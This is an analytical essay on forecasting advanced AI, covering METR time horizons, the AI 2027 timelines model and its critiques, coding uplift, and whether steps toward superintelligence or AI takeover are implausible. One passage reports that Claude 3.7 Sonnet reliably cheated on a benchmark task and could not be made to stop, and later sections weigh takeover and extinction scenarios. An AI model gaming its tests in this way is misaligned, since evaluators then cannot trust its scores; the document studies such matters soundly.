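If a system made fatal mistakes at a steady rate per hour of work, its 80% horizon would be about a third of its 50% horizon. For Opus 4.6, with a 50% horizon of about fourteen hours, that would be nearly five hours, but the measured value was about one. This suggests that the system fails at some fairly short tasks while completing some very long ones, and that difficulty for the system depends on more than a task's length. One comparison between two systems is weak evidence, especially when the fourteen-hour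 figure is so close to the limit of what METR can measure. But employers who need work done correctly four times out of five would care more about the 80% horizon than the 50% horizon.

METR's human times come from competent people who are not the best in the world and don't know the code they are working on. On some of METR's own programming problems, such outsiders took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who normally maintain the code. By METR's measure, people themselves have a horizon of only about 90 minutes, partly because METR bases a task's length only on the times of those who finished it. A system with a 12-hour horizon therefore isn't eight times as capable as a programmer.

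### Forecasting the remaining gaps

If a test leaves out part of the job, a forecaster can try to list the missing parts and estimate how long each will take. The AI Futures Project did this for *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story in which AI becomes superintelligent in 2027. *Timelines Forecast* (Lifland and Jurkovic, 2025) explains the estimates behind the story and adds forecasts from professional forecasters at the company FutureSearch.

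They forecast the arrival of a "superhuman coder". This is AI that does all the coding tasks in AI research 30 times as fast as a company's best engineer, and cheaply enough that the company could run 30 such agents for every human engineer it employs. It need not be able to choose which research to do, so it still falls short of advanced AI. (The story relies on such coders to speed up the research that remains.)

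Their simpler method extends METR's trend until the horizon is long enough, but it is hard to say how long that is. On METR's tasks, Lifland's median estimate was ten years of work, about 80 times Jurkovic's median of a month and a half. Lifland's 80% range ran from one month to 1,200 years.

Lifland and Jurkovic give more weight to a second method, which they call "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks on which METR had tested human experts for up to eight hours. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored about 0.6, close to the median expert's 0.66 after eight hours. They counted the benchmark as saturated at 1.5, roughly what they thought the best human could average. They used five of the seven tasks, dropping one because a system could do well on it by luck and another because Claude 3.7 Sonnet reliably cheated on it and METR couldn't get the model to stop.

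They then imagined a series of milestones, each strictly harder than the one before. The first is to complete month-long software tasks that come with clear instructions and automatic checks. The next adds huge bodies of code. After that the checks disappear and the instructions become vague. For each milestone the forecasters estimated how many months it would take to reach from the previous one, at the pace of progress in 2024:

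| Gap | Lifland | Jurkovic | FutureSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Month-long tasks | 18 | 16 | 12.7 |
| Large bodies of code | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| No checks, vague instructions | 6 | 3 | 18.3 |
| Several connected projects | 1.4 | 1.2 | 2 |
| Work specific to AI companies | 1.7 | 0.4 | 2.4 |
| Lower cost and higher speed | 6.9 | 6 | 13.5 |
| Anything else | 5.5 | 3 | 14.7 |

These are medians, and the ranges around them are wide. A simulation draws a value for each gap, adds the values, and shortens the total to allow for AI speeding up AI research. In April 2025 this gave median arrival dates of 2028 for Lifland, 2027 for Jurkovic and 2032 for FutureSearch. After considering factors outside the model, they settled on 2030, 2028 and 2033.

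The third row has the closest thing to a test for a first-step fallacy. If systems succeed only where a computer can check each attempt, they may be trying things until something works, which would fail in most real jobs. Jurkovic compared METR's "messier" tasks with its tidier ones. On tasks shorter than an hour, the best system in February 2025 completed about 60% of the messy ones. Systems had passed that level on the tidy ones 15 months earlier. On longer tasks, the lag was seven months.

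This is modest evidence for the continuum. If current systems lacked whatever messy work requires, their scores on messy tasks should have stayed flat while their scores on tidy tasks rose. Instead, the messy scores also rose, but later. However, METR's messy tasks still have to be tidy enough to grade, so they can't show how a system would handle a project whose managers disagree about what they want. FutureSearch gives such disagreements as one reason for its longer estimate. *Superhuman coding in AI 2027*, FutureSearch's account of where it disagrees, stresses the gap between a controlled eight-hour task with about 500 lines of code and everything an AI company's engineers do.

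### The gap that nobody has listed

The last row of the table is for an unexplained gap. The forecasters allow three to fifteen months for anything they may have left out. Lifland and Jurkovic give no detailed reasons for their figures, and FutureSearch repeats reasons it gave for work without checks.

Lifland's 80% range for this gap is 1 to 30 months. Given the curve shape he and Jurkovic use, this implies only about a 1% chance that the unlisted obstacles would take more than ten years to overcome at the 2024 pace. Anyone who takes the first-step fallacy seriously would dispute that figure. The method allows for a missing ability but assumes, with almost no argument, that it would be small.

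History gives some reason to allow more for unexplained gaps. *Comments on AI 2027* includes one critic's objection that this way of forecasting has a poor record in AI, because people are bad at knowing which abilities a job requires and discover new gaps once systems have crossed the old ones. The person replying says it was usually clearer with earlier benchmarks that solving them would leave a long way to go, but admits that people once thought a machine would need general intelligence to master chess.

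A larger allowance for something missing from current methods lowers the forecast less than one might expect. Suppose a model gives a 30% chance of superhuman coders by a certain date, and a reader thinks there is a 25% chance that current methods lack something that will take decades to find. Her estimate is then 75% of 30%, or about 23%.

### titotal's critique

*A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (titotal, June 2025) examined the method's computer code as well as its published explanation and found that the two didn't always match.

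Lifland and Jurkovic explain that they fitted a curve to past RE-Bench scores and extended it to a saturation date in 2026, but their simulation never uses that curve. Each forecaster instead entered a range of dates, and Lifland told titotal that the curve had "informed" these ranges. titotal also showed that the curve depends on the assumed maximum score. Lifland and Jurkovic set this at about 2.0 and reported that small changes to it hardly mattered. With a maximum of 1.4, however, systems would never reach a score of 1.5, and when titotal had a computer fit the maximum, the resulting curve implied that progress on the benchmark was almost over.

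titotal had less to say about the later gaps, but called them guesses about a technology that doesn't exist yet, which nobody can check.

The longest part of the critique concerns how fast time horizons grow. Lifland and Jurkovic gave a 40–45% chance to a "superexponential" curve, on which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, the next takes 4.05, then about 3.6, and so on. An endless series of such doublings adds up to a finite time:

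4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 / 0.1 = 45 months

So the horizon on this curve becomes infinite in less than four years, whatever its starting length. One reader changed the starting horizon in the simulation from 15 minutes to 15 nanoseconds, and the median arrival date for superhuman coders was still 2035.

titotal then drew six curves that arguably fit METR's data, if one accepts a plausible excuse for ignoring some of the points. One reaches superhuman coders in mid-2026, others reach them in the late 2020s or the 2030s, and one levels off and never does. titotal didn't endorse any of the six. They show that past scores can't tell a reader which kind of curve she is on, which is the first-step problem again in numerical form.

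### The forecasters' reply

Lifland and his colleagues paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes. AI Futures Project's *Response to titotal's critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, published in December 2025, accepts that the pieces of the benchmarks-and-gaps model fitted together badly and that the case for faster-than-exponential growth had been underdeveloped. One bug that titotal exposed had made the median about nine months too early. After all the corrections, including some suggested by another critic, the simpler model's median moved from August 2027 to November 2029 with Lifland's inputs. The chance of superhuman coders by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%.

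They defended the infinite horizon. METR measures tasks by how long people take, so a system that could do at least 80% of what people can do at every length would have an infinite 80% horizon by definition. They also think the planning and error-correction needed for a one-month project carry over to a four-month project better than the skills for a one-minute task carry over to a four-minute one. They said that anyone who lowers the starting horizon to nanoseconds should also lengthen the first doubling, because a system that far behind would be on an earlier, slower part of the curve.

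The argument about infinity correctly shows where the curve must end if such a system ever exists. It doesn't show that current methods will produce one, or when the acceleration would begin. Lifland guessed that the acceleration would become substantial at task lengths somewhere between a few weeks and a few months, and he called this weak evidence.

The AI Futures Project and titotal, a physicist, also disagreed about what such a model is for. titotal wants strong theory or a good match with past data before anyone bases decisions on a model, and recommends plans that would work under extreme uncertainty. The AI Futures Project answers that people have to decide anyway, and that the alternative to a flawed model is intuition alone. Someone choosing whether to start law school, for example, is betting on how soon AI will change the profession, even if she refuses to think about it. *The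 practical value of flawed models* accepts much of titotal's critique, and its author had set the chance of superexponential growth to about zero when trying out the code, but it still defends such models as useful. Mowshowitz, in *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, thinks titotal sometimes demands too close a fit with past data.

titotal is right that the graphs made the forecast look better supported than it was. But the errors moved the median by about two years. They didn't turn a likely event into a negligible one, and the critique offers no argument that superhuman coders are far off.

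### From time horizons to working speed

By April 2026, however, the forecast dates were moving earlier. In AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's leader, Daniel Kokotajlo, moved his median for an "automated coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. The automated coder is a slightly easier milestone than the superhuman coder. A company has an automated coder when it would rather dismiss its human programmers than stop using AI for programming.

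In August 2026 the AI Futures Project conceded that nobody knows what time horizon such a system would have, or whether any finite horizon would be enough. It now gives the most weight to "coding uplift", the factor by which AI speeds up programmers at AI companies. This brings the forecast closer to real work, because if AI lacked an ability that programmers need, the uplift would be lower even if tests overlooked that ability.

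The simplest version assumes that the uplift minus one doubles at a steady rate. Kokotajlo estimates an uplift of 2 today, a doubling time of five months, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. The uplift minus one then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months.

People disagree widely about the starting point. A METR study found that AI made programmers only 1.04 to 1.2 times as fast, though METR thought this too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. In a survey at the AI company Anthropic in April 2026, employees' answers averaged 4. With Kokotajlo's other numbers, the results are:

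| Uplift today | Months until an automated coder |
|---|---|
| 1.04 | 44 |
| 1.2 | 33 |
| 2 | 21 |
| 4 | 13 |

Even the lowest starting value delays the result by less than two years compared with Kokotajlo's, because steady doubling soon makes up the difference. The result depends almost entirely on whether the doubling continues. If AI soon handles every programming task that it can do well, and the rest need an ability it lacks, the uplift will level off and the table will be useless. For example, if half of a programmer's time goes to work that AI can't speed up, the uplift can't exceed 2.

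The group found it encouraging that forecasts based on time horizons, coding uplift and company revenue gave similar dates. But all three methods extend trends from current systems, so an ability those systems lack could make all three wrong. The group also admits that its choice of numbers may have been biased towards what it already believed.

The forecasters still adjust their estimates for what they may have left out. In 2025 Lifland moved his own median from the model's December 2028 to 2030 for this reason, and he now thinks the later date was better. He made a smaller adjustment to the new model's forecast because his group has tested that model more thoroughly. A colleague lowered the new model's probability that an automated coder will exist by January 2030 from 70% to 60%, and the probability for January 2035 from nearly 90% to 80%. All these figures assume that nobody deliberately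 slows AI development.

### How past forecasts have fared

The AI Futures Project also compares its 2025 story with events, and estimates that progress has been 70–90% as fast as the story predicted. The story had the Chinese government merging the country's AI projects too early, and according to the survey the group had chosen, the public pays much less attention to AI than predicted. The technical predictions were somewhat too fast but roughly on track, which is a respectable result for a forecast many people thought absurd.

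Most forecasters instead underestimated AI progress. In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, participants predicted how well AI would do on three benchmarks by mid-2025 and when it would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils. AI systems reached gold-medal level in July 2025. The superforecasters had given that a 2.3% chance of happening by then, and the experts 8.6%. Across all four questions, the superforecasters had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 9.7%, and the experts 24.6%.

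This is a good reason to distrust anyone who says that AI can't soon pass a particular test, but it is weaker evidence that forecasters underestimate how soon advanced AI will arrive. Rapid progress in language models was the main cause of all four results, so they are closer to one forecasting mistake than four.

Forecasts about the practical use of AI have often been too optimistic. Mitchell recalls a 2016 headline that predicted 10 million self-driving cars by 2020. In 1960 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, said that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Someone who looked only at such cases would conclude that people expect too much of AI.

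Lifland noticed that he and others had "consistently been surprised by progress" on tasks that are easy to evaluate, while the effect on real work was smaller than he would have expected. That pattern is consistent with a continuum on which practical use lags behind test scores, but also with AI lacking an ability that tests don't detect.

A forecaster who expected advanced AI much too late may not have been far wrong about the risk. Suppose she gave advanced AI a 30% chance of arriving this century and AI catastrophe a 0.4% chance. If recent progress persuades her to raise the 30% to 90%, and she doesn't change her estimates for the later steps between advanced AI and catastrophe, her estimate of the risk triples to 1.2%. Even if she became certain that advanced AI would arrive this century, that estimate would rise only to about 1.3%. To raise it further, she would have to think the later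 steps more likely, perhaps because an earlier arrival would leave people less time to prepare.

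## When is it fair to call an unexplained step implausible?

Nobody can yet measure the later steps in the chain, so people judge them largely by how plausible they seemed beforehand. A sceptic may say that she will consider superintelligence implausible until somebody gives her an argument for it, which puts the burden of proof on the other side.

In a criminal trial, jurors who think there is a 70% chance that a man stole a car should acquit him, because the prosecution hasn't proved its case. But the acquittal doesn't change that probability, and a neighbour would be right to consider it when deciding whether to lend him her car. Similarly, someone who hears a weak argument for AI catastrophe should keep roughly the credence she had before. If that credence was very low, she needs a reason for it other than the argument's weakness.

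### The nontrivial probability gambit

Thorstad (2025), in *Epistemics (Part 10)*, offers such a reason. He thinks strong claims about the future, including the claim that AI poses a significant near-term risk to humanity's survival, are implausible beforehand and that nobody has given enough evidence to change that. He says defenders often reply without supplying more evidence, arguing that the claim surely deserves some modest probability, such as 1%, and that 1% is enough when so much is at stake. Thorstad calls this reply the "nontrivial probability gambit".

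Thorstad objects that anyone can use it to defend any claim. His example is a "time of carols", in which everyone in the future is tied up and forced to listen to endless Christmas carols. That would be terrible, but he would give it a probability below 10^-100. There are countless claims like this, and most of them exclude one another. If no two of a thousand claims can both be true, their probabilities add up to at most 100%, so they average at most 0.1% each. Thorstad concludes that a strong claim about the future starts with a tiny probability and needs extensive argument to raise it.

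Defending a forecast by asking readers to grant a doubted step just a 1% chance also weakens the forecast more each time it is done. If a defender answers three independent doubts this way, the combined probability is one in a million.

Thorstad's main example is the "time of perils" hypothesis that the risk to humanity is very high now but will soon become very low. Longtermists, who think that improving the far future should be a top priority, often rely on it. If the risk stayed at 20% per century, humanity would last only about another 500 years on average, and preventing one catastrophe would save much less of the future than they hope. They need a version in which the risk is perhaps 10–20% this century, falls by a factor of 10,000 or more within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million or even a billion years. Thorstad sees no obvious reason to give this combination of claims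 a probability as high as 1%.

Richard Chappell, one of the people Thorstad quotes, replied in the comments that Thorstad had misread him. He had been explaining how expected value works, and his 1% was only an illustration. He meant that a model on which the stakes are enormous can matter more than all the models on which they are small, even if it has only a 1% chance of being right. Thorstad had called the case for the time of perils "inconclusive" in his original paper, and Chappell answered that an inconclusive case doesn't rule the hypothesis out. He is right, since someone can find a case inconclusive and still give its conclusion a 40% probability.

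Chappell also argued that reasonable people start with different views of what is implausible. Some of Thorstad's own assumptions seem extreme to Chappell, who reads him as assuming that people couldn't settle other star systems within two thousand years. Neither side's prior is correct by default, so whoever wants to change the other's mind has to offer an argument. Chappell adds that "implausible" is ambiguous, since a homeowner may find it implausible that her house will burn down and still buy insurance.

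Chappell's rule is fairer than one that always favours the sceptic, but it doesn't make every prior reasonable. Someone who gives 1% to each of a thousand incompatible stories has made a mistake, because the probabilities add up to 1,000%. Thorstad's counting argument rules out such priors, but it only applies to claims about as specific as their rivals. It applies to the time of carols, a single odd story that nobody is trying to bring about, but not to "Humanity will face less risk in 500 years than it does today", which covers a huge variety of futures that many people are working towards.

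Thorstad's argument therefore applies only partly to AI. A forecast of AI catastrophe this century doesn't cover the next billion years, and it includes every way in which AI could kill everyone or take permanent control. The only alternative is that no such catastrophe happens, so counting alternatives can't show that the forecast has a tiny prior probability. The forecast also matters even without astronomical stakes, since a 5% chance that everyone now alive dies is an expected loss of about 400 million lives. But the argument does work against detailed stories of how AI takes over, and against the claim that a sceptic's estimate may not go below 1%.

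In an earlier paper, *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) defines an implausible claim as one with a low prior and says that such claims need strong evidence. The lower the prior, the stronger the evidence must be. Raising a prior of 1% to 10% takes evidence with a likelihood ratio of 11, while raising a prior of one in a million to 10% takes a ratio of about 111,000. Someone who calls a step implausible should therefore say roughly what prior she has in mind, and should have a reason for it beyond the missing explanation.

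### Laws and proofs

An engineer can reject a perpetual motion machine without finding the flaw in its design, because the machine would violate conservation of energy. A critic with a comparable objection to advanced AI could reject it without knowing anything about particular systems.

Van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024), in *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, say they have one. They imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by training it on examples of what people do in different situations. She has perfect data and can use any training method anyone will ever invent. Her AI only has to choose a human-like response slightly more often than chance, and she only needs a reasonable probability of success.

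They then consider a different problem. A person sees examples, each labelled 0 or 1, and has to work out which of two cases holds. Either some short, fast program predicts every label, or no short program does noticeably better than tossing a coin. Computer scientists have shown that no method can reliably do this in a reasonable time, assuming a standard conjecture in their field is true. Van Rooij and colleagues show that if Dr. Ingenia had a fast method, she could use it to solve this problem too, so she can't have one.

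They conclude that the resources needed to build a human-like AI grow astronomically as situations become more complex, and that any system built in the next few decades will be nothing like a human mind. They accept that thinking is a kind of computation, so they don't claim that human-like AI is impossible in principle. They compare human-like AI to a flying pig, which is also possible in principle.

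Guerzhoy (2024) replies in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible* that the same proof would rule out things computers already do. If we replace human behaviour with photographs and their labels, the same steps imply that computers cannot learn to classify the pictures in ImageNet, a well-known collection, although they learned to do so more than a decade ago.

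He traces the error to an assumption about the data. The proof is about a method that works on any source of examples, including one that scrambles the answers with a secret code. Human behaviour has far more structure than that. A chess player's moves obey the rules of chess, for example, and engineers can choose a learning method that suits the structure. Showing that no method can learn quickly from every possible source therefore doesn't rule out one that learns quickly from human behaviour.

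Guerzhoy says that anyone who wants to repair the proof must define "human-like" precisely and show that human behaviour in particular is too hard to learn. He doesn't claim to have proved that advanced AI is achievable. But even a repaired proof might not apply to advanced AI as a forecaster of catastrophe understands it, because a system could match human experts at most intellectual work without imitating their behaviour.

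In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) go further and call artificial general intelligence mathematically impossible. They argue that human beings are complex systems whose behaviour no model can capture. They also reject rising benchmark scores as evidence, partly because systems may have seen the test questions in training. If they are right about the benchmarks, people have one less reason to expect advanced AI soon, but that doesn't make it impossible. Their main argument raises the same question as van Rooij's, whether a machine has to model people to do their work. Chess programs, for example, beat grandmasters without being able to predict their moves.

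Disputed proofs that advanced AI is impossible should lower an estimate of its probability only a little. If a reader would otherwise give advanced AI a 60% chance this century, and she thinks there is a 10% chance that one of these proofs is sound, her estimate falls to 54%. Conservation of energy justifies near-certainty that perpetual motion machines are impossible because generations of inventors have tried to get around it and failed, but no argument against advanced AI has a comparable record.

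### Trends

Thorstad's case against the singularity hypothesis, a version of Good's intelligence explosion, relies mostly on measured trends. Thorstad grants, for the sake of argument, that AI may reach roughly human level. He doubts the growth that the hypothesis requires after that, which must be extremely fast and continue for a long time. In one of Bostrom's models, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold by 17.9 months, and becomes infinite at 18 months.

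Growth of this kind has misled forecasters before. In 1960, researchers published a model of world population that fitted past data and implied an infinite population by 2026, but population growth slowed instead.

Thorstad thinks research usually slows down because researchers make the easy discoveries first, just as people fishing in a pond catch the easy fish first. In the 1950s, every billion dollars of drug research (adjusted for inflation) led to more than forty approved drugs in the United States, but by the 2000s it led to less than one. He also expects bottlenecks, because the parts of the work that nobody can speed up will hold back the rest. In areas such as chess, weather forecasting and protein folding, exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear improvement.

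This is a good reason to start with a low credence in explosive growth, but some of the evidence has changed since Thorstad wrote. He invited defenders to name a measure of intelligence that grows exponentially, and said nobody had given a plausible one. METR's time horizon is now a candidate, though a system that handles tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as intelligent.

The pond comparison also leaves out how many people are fishing. Between 1971 and 2014, research on computer chips became eighteen times less productive, but the chips kept improving exponentially because companies put far more money and people into it. Thorstad considers that growth in investment unsustainable, and for human researchers it probably is. But if better AI can do research, each improvement also adds researchers. Whether progress speeds up then depends on whether AI adds research effort faster than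 new ideas become harder to find.

François Chollet, an AI researcher, had made a related argument in his 2017 essay *The implausibility of intelligence explosion*. Like Grace, he pointed out that science already improves itself without exploding, and added that it has needed exponentially growing resources to make roughly steady progress. He also argued that intelligence depends on its surroundings, so a brilliant mind on its own can't accomplish much. Yudkowsky replied that humans gained enormous power over their surroundings even though their brains differ only modestly from those of chimpanzees. Chollet's comparison with science also has a weakness, because scientists have improved their instruments and methods but have had roughly the same brains throughout. The record therefore doesn't show what happens when researchers themselves get smarter.

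*Rebooting the Singularity*, a forum post about a paper by Tom Davidson and a co-author, responds by separating a strong singularity hypothesis from a weak one. It argues that a weaker period of rapid progress would be nearly as dangerous, and that the weak hypothesis is much easier to defend. In an October 2025 interview on the podcast Into AI Safety, Thorstad called this a way for people to back out of what they had said, and argued that the weaker claim is a different one that needs its own discussion. He is right that people should say which hypothesis they mean, but his arguments against sustained, explosive growth don't automatically refute the weak one.

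Part of the disagreement is about how much copies of a single researcher would contribute. In the comments on the post, the co-author imagines duplicating Ava, a talented researcher at a top AI company. He expects many copies of her to contribute about as much as the same number of newly hired engineers, or more, because a company hiring that many people would run out of the best candidates. A commenter answers that the copies would share all of Ava's blind spots, and that science advances through disagreement between different people. If the commenter is right, a million copies of an AI researcher could contribute far less than a million different researchers. Nobody has tested this with a system that can do all of a researcher's work.

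### Too much detail

It can also be fair to call a step implausible if it requires many particular things to happen. Each added requirement can only lower the probability, even though it may make the story more convincing, as the experiment with professional forecasters showed. This objection applies well to the time of perils hypothesis. If someone gives its claims probabilities of 30%, 30%, 10% and 5%, each assuming the earlier ones are true, the whole hypothesis has a probability of about 1 in 2,200.

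A critic has to check which details the forecast needs before using this objection fairly. Suppose someone predicts that a thief will steal a painting from a museum by climbing through the skylight on a Tuesday. That story is very improbable, but the museum can't conclude that the painting is safe, because the thief could use the door on a Friday. If the skylight were the only way in and the museum unlocked it only on Tuesdays, both details would count against a theft. A writer who describes an AI takeover in detail is usually giving an example of how one could happen, in which case the objection shows only that this version is unlikely.

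### Unexplained, strange or familiar from films

People often call a step implausible just because nobody knows how it would happen. As the earlier calculation showed, this ignorance is strong evidence against the step happening in the next two years but weak evidence against it happening in the next fifty. The evidence is weaker still if nature has already done something similar. Steven Byrnes, who expects a new kind of AI to replace today's language models, argues in *Foom & Doom 1* that the human brain proves that a much better learning method exists. Nobody knows how the brain's outer layer works, but it enabled people to invent farming, science and rockets without evolving separately for each.

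Byrnes considers the objection that if such a method existed, somebody would have found it by now. He admits that highly profitable technologies rarely appear suddenly, years after people could have invented them. But he mentions exceptions, including wheeled suitcases, and points out that nobody has solved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem in mathematics, despite a million-dollar prize. His examples show that a good idea can go unnoticed, but they don't show that anyone will find this method soon.

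Strangeness is an even weaker reason to call a step implausible. Chappell quotes Thorstad as calling it "gag-inducingly counterintuitive" that superintelligent AI might make the world radically safer. But what feels strange depends on what a person is used to, and someone from 1800 would have found a transatlantic phone call very strange. A feeling of strangeness is good evidence where people have learned from experience, as when a mechanic hears an odd noise from an engine, but nobody has experience with superintelligence.

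The resemblance between AI takeover and science fiction hardly changes how likely a takeover is, though many people also dismiss the idea for that reason. Novelists choose subjects that make exciting stories, whether or not the events could occur. They wrote about travel to the moon, which happened, and about time travel, which hasn't. The resemblance would count against a forecast only if the forecaster had got the idea from a film and had no other reason to believe it.

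### Three steps

These tests give different results for three steps that people often dismiss together:

| Step | Law or proof against it | Measured trends | Detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI by 2100 | Disputed proofs | Mostly in its favour | Little |
| Superintelligence within days of advanced AI | None | Mostly against it | An extremely short deadline |
| Extinction by molecular machines | None known | Slow progress | One specific weapon |

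It isn't fair to call advanced AI by 2100 implausible. No accepted law or proof rules it out, AI has been improving quickly, and the forecast doesn't specify a method. Someone could still think it unlikely and give it a 20% chance, for example because she expects current methods to stop producing progress and new ones to take a century. But she would be expressing an opinion about the pace of research without identifying anything extraordinary about the step.

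Superintelligence within days is a much stronger claim. The best current evidence comes from Cunningham and colleagues, who estimated how strongly AI progress feeds back into AI research. They use an index from the research group Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, and they estimate that making AI algorithms 1% more efficient raises the score by about 0.065 points. If each point made research 15% more productive, that increase would add about 1% to research effort, which would make algorithms about another 1% more efficient, and progress could sustain itself. But from programmers' reports of how much AI helps them, they estimate that each point adds only around 9%. A 1% improvement then leads to a further 0.6%, and the effect dies out.

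The 15% threshold is uncertain, however. They assume that algorithms become three times as efficient each year, but the studies they review give various other rates. Keeping their other numbers fixed, the threshold changes as follows:

| Yearly improvement in algorithms | Productivity gain per point needed |
|---|---|
| 2.5 times | 18% |
| 3 times | 15% |
| 3.5 times | 13% |
| 10 times | 7% |

With the last rate, 9% would already be enough. But they assume that research effort has been tripling each year, and it may now be growing faster. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power used to run AI for internal coding had grown a hundredfold in six months. If effort is growing faster than they assume, each unit of it achieves less, and the threshold is higher.

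The companies' other measurements show that AI is helping more, but not how much it has sped up research. At Anthropic, the code each engineer adds per day rose about eightfold between 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, but an engineer who adds eight times as much code hasn't necessarily made eight times as much progress. In a METR survey, technical workers said AI made them 1.4 to 2 times as productive.

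Even if the loop becomes strong enough, superintelligence need not arrive within days. Cunningham and colleagues expect growth spurts that end when AI has improved the parts it is good at improving and the other parts limit further growth. Some parts have little room to improve. For example, if a program already uses 50% of a chip's capacity, nobody can more than double its efficiency.

Suppose that getting from advanced AI to superintelligence would take five years at today's pace. To finish in a week, research would have to go about 260 times as fast. If 1% of the work couldn't go any faster, that part alone would take 18 days. If 10% couldn't, that part would take six months. Experiments are a likely bottleneck, since they took up 90% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024, according to one estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite.

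Byrnes gives the best argument on the other side. He thinks the trends describe the wrong kind of AI. He expects that once researchers find the brain's method and get it to do anything impressive, they will need only 0 to 30 more person-years of work to reach superintelligence. He also thinks a single gaming graphics card could train a human-level system. If he is right, a thousand AI researchers working at ten times human speed could do 30 person-years of work in about a day. But his argument relies on guesses about how simple the method is and how little experimenting it needs, and he admits he is unsure of the numbers.

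Suppose someone thinks such a discovery has a 10% chance of happening and, if it happens, a 20% chance of producing superintelligence within days. The probability of reaching superintelligence by this route is then 2%. So it is fair to call the step implausible if that means unlikely, because the trends we can measure count against it. But a probability of one in a million would require near-certainty that no such discovery will happen. A forecast of catastrophe doesn't need this step, since AI that becomes superintelligent over three years could still be dangerous.

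The third step is extinction by a particular technology. Yudkowsky has suggested that a superintelligence might build "diamondoid bacteria", microscopic machines that copy themselves, spread through the air and kill everyone at once. In *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* (2023), titotal reviewed the research behind this idea and found a small field in which experimenters hadn't managed even the basic steps of building diamond structures atom by atom. A defender can answer that a superintelligence would be far better at this than a few underfunded scientists. titotal replies that it would still have to run many experiments, which take time, equipment and people's cooperation.

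Both the trend and the details make it fair to call this weapon implausible as a near-term threat. But Yudkowsky offered it as one example of what a superintelligence might do. Suppose a forecaster puts the risk of AI catastrophe at 5%, of which 0.2 percentage points come from molecular machines. If titotal convinces her that they are impossible, her estimate falls to 4.8%. It falls by less if she thinks an AI that couldn't build them would use something else.

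### Unexplained steps in reassuring forecasts

Hopeful forecasts have gaps too, and in the podcast interview Thorstad points to one in the time of perils hypothesis. When he asks why the risk should fall so far, people tell him that if AI doesn't kill everyone, it will become so intelligent that it protects humanity from nearly every danger. He asks where the AI would get such powers, if not from the explosive growth that he considers implausible. This is a fair question, and people who predict disaster from the same powers have to answer it too.

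Another common prediction is that progress will level off. It must eventually, because resources are finite. A good reason to expect a slowdown fairly soon is that companies have been increasing the computing power they use to train AI by a factor of four to five each year. Five more years at a factor of 4.5 would require more than 1,800 times as much computing power as today, and electricity or money may run short first. Cunningham and colleagues note that improvements in algorithms have historically depended on growing computing power, so those improvements might slow down too.

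The prediction that AI progress will level off is only reassuring if it levels off before AI becomes dangerous, and the evidence for a slowdown doesn't show where that will happen. World population never became infinite, for example, but it kept growing for decades after 1960. The human brain shows that physics allows human-level intelligence, and the limit is unlikely to be exactly there. Someone who is confident that AI will stay below that level needs to identify what will stop it, because saying only that growth always ends leaves a step unexplained.

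People also say that researchers will solve the safety problem in time. Nothing known makes this impossible, and companies have a commercial reason to want systems that do as customers ask. However, nobody yet has a method that reliably works on systems smarter than people, and there is no long record to help predict when somebody will find one. The prediction also requires both that someone find the method before it is needed and that everyone able to build a dangerous system use it. If Byrnes is right about how cheap training will be, tens of thousands of groups around the world could build one.

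None of this makes a solution implausible, and someone could reasonably think one is likely. But a very low risk estimate may require much more confidence than that. Suppose a person gives superintelligence a 50% chance this century and thinks it has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe if nobody has solved the safety problem by then. To get a total risk of one in a million, she would have to believe there is only a 1 in 50,000 chance that nobody solves it in time.
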